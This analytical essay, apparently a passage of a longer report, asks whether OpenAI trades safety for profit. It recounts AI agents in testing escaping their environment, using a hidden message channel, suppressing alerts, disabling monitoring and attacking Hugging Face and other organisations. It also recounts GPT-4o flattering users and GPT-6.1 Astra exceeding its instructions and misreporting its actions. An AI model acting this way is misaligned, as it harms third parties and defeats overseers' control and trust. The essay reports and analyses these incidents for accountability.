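Honesty also matters because OpenAI relied on its board to keep commercial pressure in check. McCauley said the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed, since directors can't delay a launch they first hear about on Twitter. The testimony therefore supports the view that one of OpenAI's main safeguards was weak, whatever Altman's reasons for telling the board so little.

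The GPT-4 Turbo episode comes closest to connecting dishonesty with a sacrifice of safety, because Altman's statement would have removed a safety check if Murati had accepted it. Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a review, and Schizer said no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. But that assumption conflicts with Murati's evidence that the review took place. A message in which Altman asked to skip the review to meet a launch date would be strong evidence that he traded safety for business. Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

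## OpenAI's fast release of GPT-4o and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Most of the insiders' evidence is about what people at OpenAI said to one another. A release decision is easier to check, because the launch date, the published test results and the model are public. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after a week of safety tests that some of its staff thought were rushed. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the next month, because the model did badly in safety tests. Altman was chief executive both times, so readers can use the two decisions to compare OpenAI with its own past.

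### A week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. That July the Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the newspaper's sources complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

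An unnamed member of the team that ran these tests confirmed to the Post that the testing took a single week. This person said a week was enough but conceded that it was not the best way to do the testing. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal cited sources who said executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's developer conference, which opened on 14 May. The safety staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. A later analysis reportedly found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs, and staff then worked on a fix.

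OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. It rated the model a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action, and a borderline medium risk for persuasion. Articles by GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than articles by people, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated medium but not one rated high. The card is therefore consistent with the Journal's story only if the fix worked, or if the standard the model exceeded was stricter than the limit for release.

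The card also shows that the "week of tests" was only part of the testing. More than 100 outside testers tried versions of the model from early March to late June. Some of this testing came after the launch, but OpenAI had held back GPT-4o's new voice features. In June it postponed them by another month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content and partly to prepare its computers for the demand.

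These reports are good evidence of how OpenAI allocated time, since its own employee confirmed the one-week testing period, and of commercial pressure, if the Journal is right about Google. The tests that staff finished before the launch came out well enough, so the reports don't show that OpenAI's leaders knew of a danger and ignored it. They also don't show whether the leaders would have moved the launch date after a bad result, which is the more important question about their priorities.

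### The update that flattered users

That question did arise over an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published an unusually frank explanation on 2 May.

According to OpenAI, its standard tests and a trial of the new version with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

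OpenAI also said that part of the cause was that it had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, and this change, combined with others, weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

The episode is better evidence about a specific decision than anything known about May 2024, because testers raised a concern and the company considered it but launched anyway. It is much weaker evidence that profit drove the decision. User ratings measure whether people like a product, which matters commercially, but OpenAI could also have believed that users can tell whether an answer is helpful. The testers' warning was also vague, which gives OpenAI much more of an excuse than if it had ignored a failed test for a known danger.

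The quick withdrawal is weak evidence in OpenAI's favour. Users were mocking the update in public, so a company that cared only about its product's popularity would also have withdrawn it. OpenAI then made a more demanding promise to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good and the only evidence was an expert's impression.

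### How Raine v. OpenAI uses the launch date

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. They allege that the model encouraged him and helped him plan his death.

Their complaint uses the events of May 2024 to argue that OpenAI released a defective product because it valued being first more than finding the defect. It alleges that Altman personally moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, that this compressed months of planned safety work into one week, and that OpenAI's valuation later rose from $86 billion to $300 billion.

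The Raines don't need to prove all of this to win. They can show that a product's design was defective, or that its maker gave too little warning, without showing why the company sold it. Motive matters more for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. California allows them for malice, which includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The plaintiff has to prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in the rest of a civil case. A chief executive who cancelled a test to beat Google, knowing the test was necessary, would come close to that definition, but one who was told that a week of testing was enough would not.

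The argument is weakest where it connects the shortened tests to the death. The rushed tests that the Post described were for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Two more weeks of them might have revealed nothing about how the model treats a distressed teenager over thousands of messages. The Raines need to show that, on the longer schedule, OpenAI would or should have tested the model's behavior in such conversations. Tests of this kind are possible, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes mental health tests with simulated users who try to draw the model into bad answers.

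OpenAI also had eleven months between the launch and Adam's death to find and fix the problem, whatever it had done in May 2024. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its instructions on conversations about suicide, once just before the launch and again in February 2025. If OpenAI's files show why, they would be better evidence of motive than the launch date, because the instructions concern the danger that the family says led to their son's death.

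OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18. Much of this defense concerns what caused his death, so if it is true, OpenAI might owe the family nothing even if its leaders rushed the launch for money.

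### The suits by eight states

By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state courts. Florida was the first state to sue, in June.

The eight states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI misled consumers about the chatbot's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving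 AI until OpenAI shows that such AI is aligned with human values.

Prosecutors described OpenAI's conduct as a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). But the suits rest on consumer protection laws, under which the states mainly have to show that OpenAI deceived people or treated them unfairly. A judgment against OpenAI would not necessarily establish that profit was the motive.

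The states can cite the flattery update as a documented case in which OpenAI itself described ChatGPT as overly agreeable. OpenAI can reply that a company that wanted as much flattery as users would accept had no obvious reason to add a test for it. Linking agreeableness to profit requires separate evidence. ChatGPT carried no advertising in April 2025, and OpenAI had to pay for the computing power used by every extra message, so longer conversations helped it financially only if they kept people subscribing or attracted investors.

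OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It had also introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. If the comparison with other products is accurate, it counts against the charge that OpenAI was worse than its competitors, but it would not show that the protections were adequate. The parental controls arrived in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued and more than two years after ChatGPT had become popular with teenagers.

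### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

By autumn 2026 OpenAI was selling agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two related models, Sol and Luna, later that month. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and that it was meant to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

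On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour (Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)). The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

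The two faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its instructions and hides what it did, it may repeat the action many times before anybody notices, whereas an honest report would give its user a chance to undo the damage.

News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or cancelled it. The journalist Jasper Jackson wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) that OpenAI had given up this version but planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same underlying model. So dropping the release did not waste most of the money OpenAI had spent on training.

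The shelving also came during a period of security incidents and training pauses at OpenAI. In July an OpenAI research model had broken out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 20 September an agent in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot over the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The September account comes from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's November risk statement.

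In its statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A model has to pass one safety review before staff can use it outside the isolated research systems, and another before the public can use it. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

### When a delay is a costly signal

The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of costly signals in 1973, with education as his example. An employer can infer from a degree that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able workers can manage the degree and less able workers would find it too hard.

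The relevant cost of delaying a release is what the company loses by waiting, minus any commercial benefit of the delay. Suppose Northmoor can earn $80 million more by launching a flawed model now instead of in six weeks, and expects the flaw to cost it $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Leaders who care only about money would launch and come out $50 million ahead, so waiting would be good evidence that Northmoor's leaders care about something else. If the expected cost of the flaw were $120 million, leaders who care only about money would wait too, so waiting would be almost no evidence of their priorities.

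In the first case, for example, leaders who put safety first might wait with probability 0.8 and leaders who put profit first with probability 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 8. In the second case, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.8, a ratio of about 1.1.

A refusal to wait, by contrast, is more revealing when waiting would have done the company little harm. If a delay would ruin Northmoor, even careful leaders might launch with a probability of 0.6, against 0.95 for greedy ones, so greedy leaders are only about 1.6 times as likely to launch. If a delay would do almost no harm, the probabilities might be 0.05 for careful leaders and 0.3 for greedy ones, which makes greedy leaders 6 times as likely to launch. So OpenAI's critics have a stronger case over GPT-4o if another week of tests would have done the company little harm, and its defenders have a stronger case over GPT-6.1 Astra if shelving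 the model was expensive.

### What waiting cost OpenAI

Mobile app revenue gives a rough figure for part of what delaying GPT-4o would have cost OpenAI. The research firm Appfigures estimated that ChatGPT's mobile app brought in $4.2 million, after the app stores' fees, in the five days from the launch. It usually brought in about $490,000 a day, so the launch added about $1.7 million. OpenAI's total revenue was reportedly running at $3.4 billion a year, or about $65 million a week. A week's delay would therefore have put off app revenue equal to less than 3% of OpenAI's total for a week.

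That leaves out the attention, which OpenAI's leaders probably cared about most. A launch on 20 May would have followed Google's announcements instead of overshadowing them. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate what that attention was worth, but the company was raising money that year, so it may have been worth far more than the app sales. But a leader who gave up a week of tests for headlines would be a fair example of putting commerce first, if he understood how useful those tests would have been.

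| | GPT-4o, if launched a week later | GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved |
|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | One week | Two to seven weeks, until a successor |
| Lost or postponed sales | About $1.7 million through the app, plus other channels | Sales of an upgrade, amount not public |
| Gain to rivals | Google would have had the first announcement | Some users promised to switch to Anthropic |
| What limited the cost | Existing models continued to sell | Three new models that month, and the underlying model remained usable |

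OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, so customers waited between two and seven weeks for a better Astra, depending on when in October the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation one day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), and Jackson thought that having to scrap a model just then would hurt. But the best model OpenAI had ever sold was less than a month old at the time.

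By this reckoning, the shelving was a costly signal of moderate strength. OpenAI's other measures that summer may have been more expensive. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding its secure environments. It also estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, an expense that would recur for as long as the monitoring continued. But OpenAI had just let its own agents attack another company, and any business in that position would have had to repair its security. A profit-seeking company would therefore have spent much of this money too.

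### Commercial reasons to withhold a model

GPT-6.1 Astra may simply have been a poor product. Businesses buy agents to do work unsupervised, and they can't rely on one that exceeds its instructions and misreports the result. OpenAI's customers would have noticed this quickly. The same test results could have led a manager with no interest in catastrophic risk to cancel the release. Safety and quality overlapped much more here than with GPT-4o, which was very popular with the users it flattered.

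Liability was also growing. OpenAI was already defending itself against Florida and many private plaintiffs, and releasing a model after finding it more deceptive in its own tests would have given future plaintiffs strong evidence. The sums in such cases can be large. Before the October suits, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If liability did persuade OpenAI to wait, the law was working as intended, but the decision would be weaker evidence of its leaders' own priorities.

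Cancelling the launch could also help OpenAI's reputation, by making the company look responsible or by suggesting that its technology was almost too powerful to sell. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the day after the announcement, and their companies were under pressure to answer for abuse of their models. A stock-market listing was also possible.

The charge that it was a publicity stunt is the least convincing of these. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, not OpenAI, although companies do sometimes plan leaks. Jackson points to signs, which OpenAI would have noticed, that investors were reacting badly to talk about unsafe models. News that a model deceives people is also bad publicity for an agent that customers are supposed to trust with their email and code.

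None of these motives excludes a concern for safety, and OpenAI's staff may have seen both as reasons to shelve the model, which makes the decision hard to interpret. The Astra case would be much stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities if customers would not have noticed the faults, for example if the model had been excellent at office work and had failed only a test of whether it would help to make a biological weapon.

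### Priorities, regulation or risk

The simplest explanation for the difference between 2024 and 2026 is that the models had become more dangerous. GPT-4o's system card rated it a low risk for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) put GPT-6 Astra in the highest category, Critical. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company with the same priorities in both years would rush the first model and hesitate over the second.

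OpenAI treated the danger as new. It told reporters that the original version of its safety framework, written mostly in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This demand is stricter than any OpenAI accepted in 2024, although the document calls full safety cases an aspiration.

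Regulation had changed too. In May 2024 no American law governed the release of a frontier model. By 2026 California required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, the European Union had its own rules, and OpenAI was bound by its agreement with California's attorney general. These rules made a careless release riskier for the company, but none of them sets a limit on how deceptive a released model may be. They can explain why OpenAI documented its decisions and took its own tests more seriously, though they explain less well why it shelved this particular model.

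There is some evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed. In May 2025 it promised to let deception block a launch even when other measures looked good, and in September 2026 it did so. The order matters because a company can invent a principle to fit a decision it has already made. But OpenAI also faced more than a year of criticism and lawsuits in between, and a profit-seeking company could have learned from them that carelessness was expensive.

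There is also evidence against it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune (2025)). With this clause OpenAI came close to conceding the industry-wide claim, because it tied its own standard partly to its competitors'. OpenAI didn't use the clause to justify releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, but its competitors gave it no obvious occasion to, and it had a newly launched model to sell.

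The better-supported view is that OpenAI acted differently mainly because the risk was greater, and secondarily because of liability and regulation, and that any change in what its leaders value remains unproven. The decision to shelve Astra still counts against the strongest claim about OpenAI, that it always favours revenue when revenue and safety conflict. Responsibility for such decisions has changed less. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for its choice but calls it negligent to leave such choices to any private company, because rivals that are behind have huge incentives to "blast through safety concerns".

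It is also unclear how strict OpenAI's safety standard is. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for doing worse than GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, it had made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, using fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. If OpenAI mainly judges a new model against the last one, releasing a bad model can lower the standard for the next, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damage they had seen before.

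## California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The damage happened during testing, whereas the disputes over GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra were about whether a model was ready for the public. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. Six days later he wrote in his newsletter that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His claim is about one developer, and he can demand documents.

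### The attack and the signs before it

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well its models could hack. Some of the exercises may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. The agents had also found an unintended way to leave one another messages, so one agent's discovery could help the rest.

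About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications.

The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

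| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message system and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and the staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after the agents cause an outage, and tests later resume |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
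| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. In the complaint, Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have heard about it from Hugging Face days later. But in a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, although Hugging Face had already begun to contain it when the two companies' teams spoke. Both versions could be partly true, since Hugging Face's public report may have helped OpenAI understand its own alert. Even by OpenAI's dates, that alert came eight days after the break-in.

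### What California alleges and what it infers

Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that he believes them but can't yet vouch for them first-hand. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, broke its own policies, lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, misled the public about its safeguards and resisted his subpoenas. From this he infers that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety and accountability.

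The allegations could all be true without OpenAI having such a culture. Each is evidence of one only when combined with some further fact about what people at OpenAI knew or why they acted.

| Allegation | What would make it evidence of a growth-first culture | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored or missed warning signs | Managers understood the signs and continued the tests to save time | The team that saw the signs in May didn't reach the people who handled the July outage |
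| Broke its own policies | A manager waived a rule to meet a deadline | Nobody realised that the rule covered these tests |
| Lost control more than 80 times | OpenAI knew the count was rising and changed nothing | OpenAI found many of the cases only when it looked back, and nobody knows how to make such agents fully reliable |
| Misled the public about safeguards | The people who wrote the assurances knew they were false | The assurances were true of released products, and their writers assumed the same of tests |
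| Resisted subpoenas | The withheld files show people trading safety for speed | OpenAI's lawyers wanted to give other plaintiffs as little as possible |

OpenAI has conceded part of the first allegation, writing that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It says the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the message system that another team had noticed in May. If so, OpenAI missed that sign through poor communication. The alert of 27 June is more damaging, because on-call staff traced it to agents using the message system to move through the network and decided not to stop the test.

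That decision would support Bonta's inference if the staff were afraid to interrupt research, or if they asked a manager who refused because of a deadline, but it would suggest incompetence if they misunderstood what they saw. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the staff on call in June may not have known whether they could.

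California also complains that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from its experimental models. OpenAI had a good reason to remove one kind, the training and filters that make a model refuse to hack. A developer has to switch these off to find out the most harm a model could do, because otherwise the test measures the model's refusals. OpenAI was running this test partly to decide what safeguards the models would need, so the attack resulted from safety work as well as product development.

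That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because watching an agent doesn't make it worse at hacking. OpenAI already had AI systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many large training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. Monitoring costs money, and OpenAI later estimated that it takes 20% more computing power. California's best evidence would be an email showing that a manager, to save time or computing power, rejected a proposal to monitor the tests. If everyone had trusted the test environment to contain the agents, the failure to monitor them would be a serious mistake but not a choice of profit over safety.

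There is some evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. The Stack, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, after earlier tests showed that models could escape. OpenAI would be in a much worse position if its chief executive read the warning and changed nothing than if the warning stayed with one research team.

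Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the signs in May and June or the first decision to resume testing. For those, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account, at least until discovery in the lawsuit.

California relies on the same statute as the nonprofits suing all five developers, and neither has to prove anything about motive or culture to win. An inference about either may still affect the penalty, because a judge can consider how wilful the misconduct was. Bonta wants up to $2,500 for each violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The total would be at most $400,000 if a judge counted only the 80 incidents as violations, or $5 billion if the judge counted misled users and there were a million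 of them. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and to change how it tests its models.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In a fuller version of his statement, quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, he listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one and notifying the affected organisations. By early December, news outlets had not reported any answer from OpenAI in court.

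Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

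Other labs have found that capable agents sometimes cheat and exceed their instructions, and nobody can yet build an agent that never misbehaves. Developers still have to contain the agents they build. California's complaint is about how OpenAI tested such agents and what it told the public.

OpenAI's own findings also weaken the claim that the attack was unavoidable. After the incident, it measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results benefit from hindsight. OpenAI improved its monitoring after seeing what the agents had done, so the version available in early July might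 have caught less. Still, OpenAI didn't use tools it already had that would probably have made these tests less dangerous.

California has sued only OpenAI over such incidents, but the California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry. The office had a reason to begin with OpenAI, whose agents took over parts of another company's platform for days. The complaint also covers intrusions at the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). Fifteen states had demanded transparency from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's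 Office.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80 losses of control, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted letters and emails to outsiders. OpenAI calls its effort "extensive and transparent". OpenAI could have been frank about the Hugging Face attack, which was already public, while saying much less about the other incidents. The undisclosed incidents might be trivial, or OpenAI might still have been investigating them, so California would need to show that some were serious enough that omitting them misled the public.

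OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cites that report against the company. If companies expect their admissions to be used against them in lawsuits, they have a reason to make fewer of them.

### Anthropic's incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Because of what happened at OpenAI, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs, according to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*.

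In each case, Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected. OpenAI's agents had to get past the controls around them, and some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised before they continued. Anthropic's incidents therefore reflect less badly on its models, which had some reason to think the targets were not real. They don't reflect much better on the company, because leaving a test connected to the internet is a simpler mistake than failing to foresee an unknown software flaw.

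What an incident shows about a company also depends on who ran the test. Suppose an outside evaluator tests a Northmoor model in its own environment, with the safeguards off, and the model attacks a real software project. That would be evidence about how Northmoor trained the model, but not about how well Northmoor contains or monitors its own tests. If a rival's model did the same in that test, the cause would more likely be a weakness in the training methods the companies share than the culture of either one.

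Other incidents at Anthropic are not quite like the three from its review. One agent sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits suing five developers cite a report that Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Neither incident resembles a takeover of another company's servers, but both involved outsiders who had not agreed to be part of an experiment.

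### How to compare incident records

OpenAI's 80 incidents and the three in Anthropic's review are hard to compare, because each total depends on how much the company tests its agents, how well it looks for trouble and what it counts as an incident.

| | Northmoor | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 80 | 3 |
| Test runs | 4 million | 100,000 |
| Reported incidents per million runs | 20 | 30 |
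| Share of its incidents the company finds | 80% | 30% |
| Likely true incidents per million runs | 25 | 100 |

Northmoor reports almost 27 times as many incidents because it tests more and searches harder for them, but its agents are a quarter as likely to cause one in any given run.

OpenAI has not published the number of runs behind its 80 incidents. At Anthropic's rate of 3 incidents in 141,006 runs, 80 incidents would correspond to about 3.8 million runs, a large but possible number for a company that runs agents by the hundred. This calculation mixes two definitions of an incident, because Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while OpenAI's count may include losses of control that stayed inside its own network. Counting incidents also gives an attack by 700 agents the same weight as a single agent fetching a forbidden web page.

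Besides rates, a fair comparison therefore needs to cover how quickly each company noticed, what safeguards were running and how willing it was to report.

| What to compare | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents for the amount of agent activity | More than 80 losses of control, number of runs unknown | 3 incidents in 141,006 reviewed runs |
| Time to detection | 8 days after the Hugging Face break-in, and over 7 weeks after staff first saw unauthorised internet access | Found in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
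| Safeguards in force | Refusals reduced, reasoning monitors not running, internet access restricted | Environment meant to be offline but left connected |
| Willingness to report | Disclosed its role two days after its own alert, but only 27 incidents in all, according to California | Published the results of its own review within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure |

Neither company did well on detection. OpenAI took eight days to notice an attack that the victim had already found, and Anthropic might not have found its own incidents if OpenAI's hadn't made the news. Anthropic has the better case on reporting, since it searched its records without a subpoena and disclosed how many runs it had searched. But its decision to report was easier, because OpenAI had already received the worst publicity.

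The size of the attack counts against OpenAI, as do the warning signs it had in May and June. Evidence that Anthropic or Meta had similar warnings and stopped their tests would show that OpenAI's own conduct explains the difference. Without that evidence, OpenAI may have been the more careless company, or it may have had the most agents running when models became capable of such an attack.

### The European Commission's questions to both companies

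The European Commission can better make the comparison because it has questioned both companies. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on matters including security and external evaluation. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

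Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the EU could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The European Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Under the EU's AI Act, fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The investigations may never address which company was more careful. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies win on the exemption, that would show a gap in the law but nothing about their conduct. If the Commission proceeds, its questions about monitoring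 and detection could produce the figures that outsiders lack, though these might not be made public. The Commission could also decide whether each company met its duties without finding out why one failed.

### When other companies have the same problem

Incidents at other companies weaken the claim about OpenAI in particular, for the same reason that Russell's evidence about incentives made Musk's case harder. If developers with different leaders and investors all lose control of their agents, then losing control is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders value. The incidents better support the claim about the whole industry, or the view that the technology is hard to control whoever builds it. In that sense, Pusateri's reply is a reason for stricter rules on every developer, and he did call for industry-wide safety standards.

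Even if Anthropic had made a similar mistake, it wouldn't follow that OpenAI acted acceptably, and Hugging Face's losses would be the same. American courts have long refused to treat a careless practice as acceptable because a whole industry follows it. In the T.J. Hooper case, tugboats lost their barges in a storm in 1928 because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. An appeal court still held the tugs' owners liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution that is cheap and available.

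Monitoring may be the precaution OpenAI should have taken, since the company already had it and was using it elsewhere. If Anthropic, Google and Meta also left comparable tests unmonitored, California could still argue that all of them should have known better, but not that OpenAI was unusual. If the others were monitoring theirs, OpenAI fell below the normal practice of an industry that was itself in a hurry, and California would have a much better reason to ask why OpenAI was hurrying.

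## Anthropic's dropped pause commitment and the "not a safe AI company" statement

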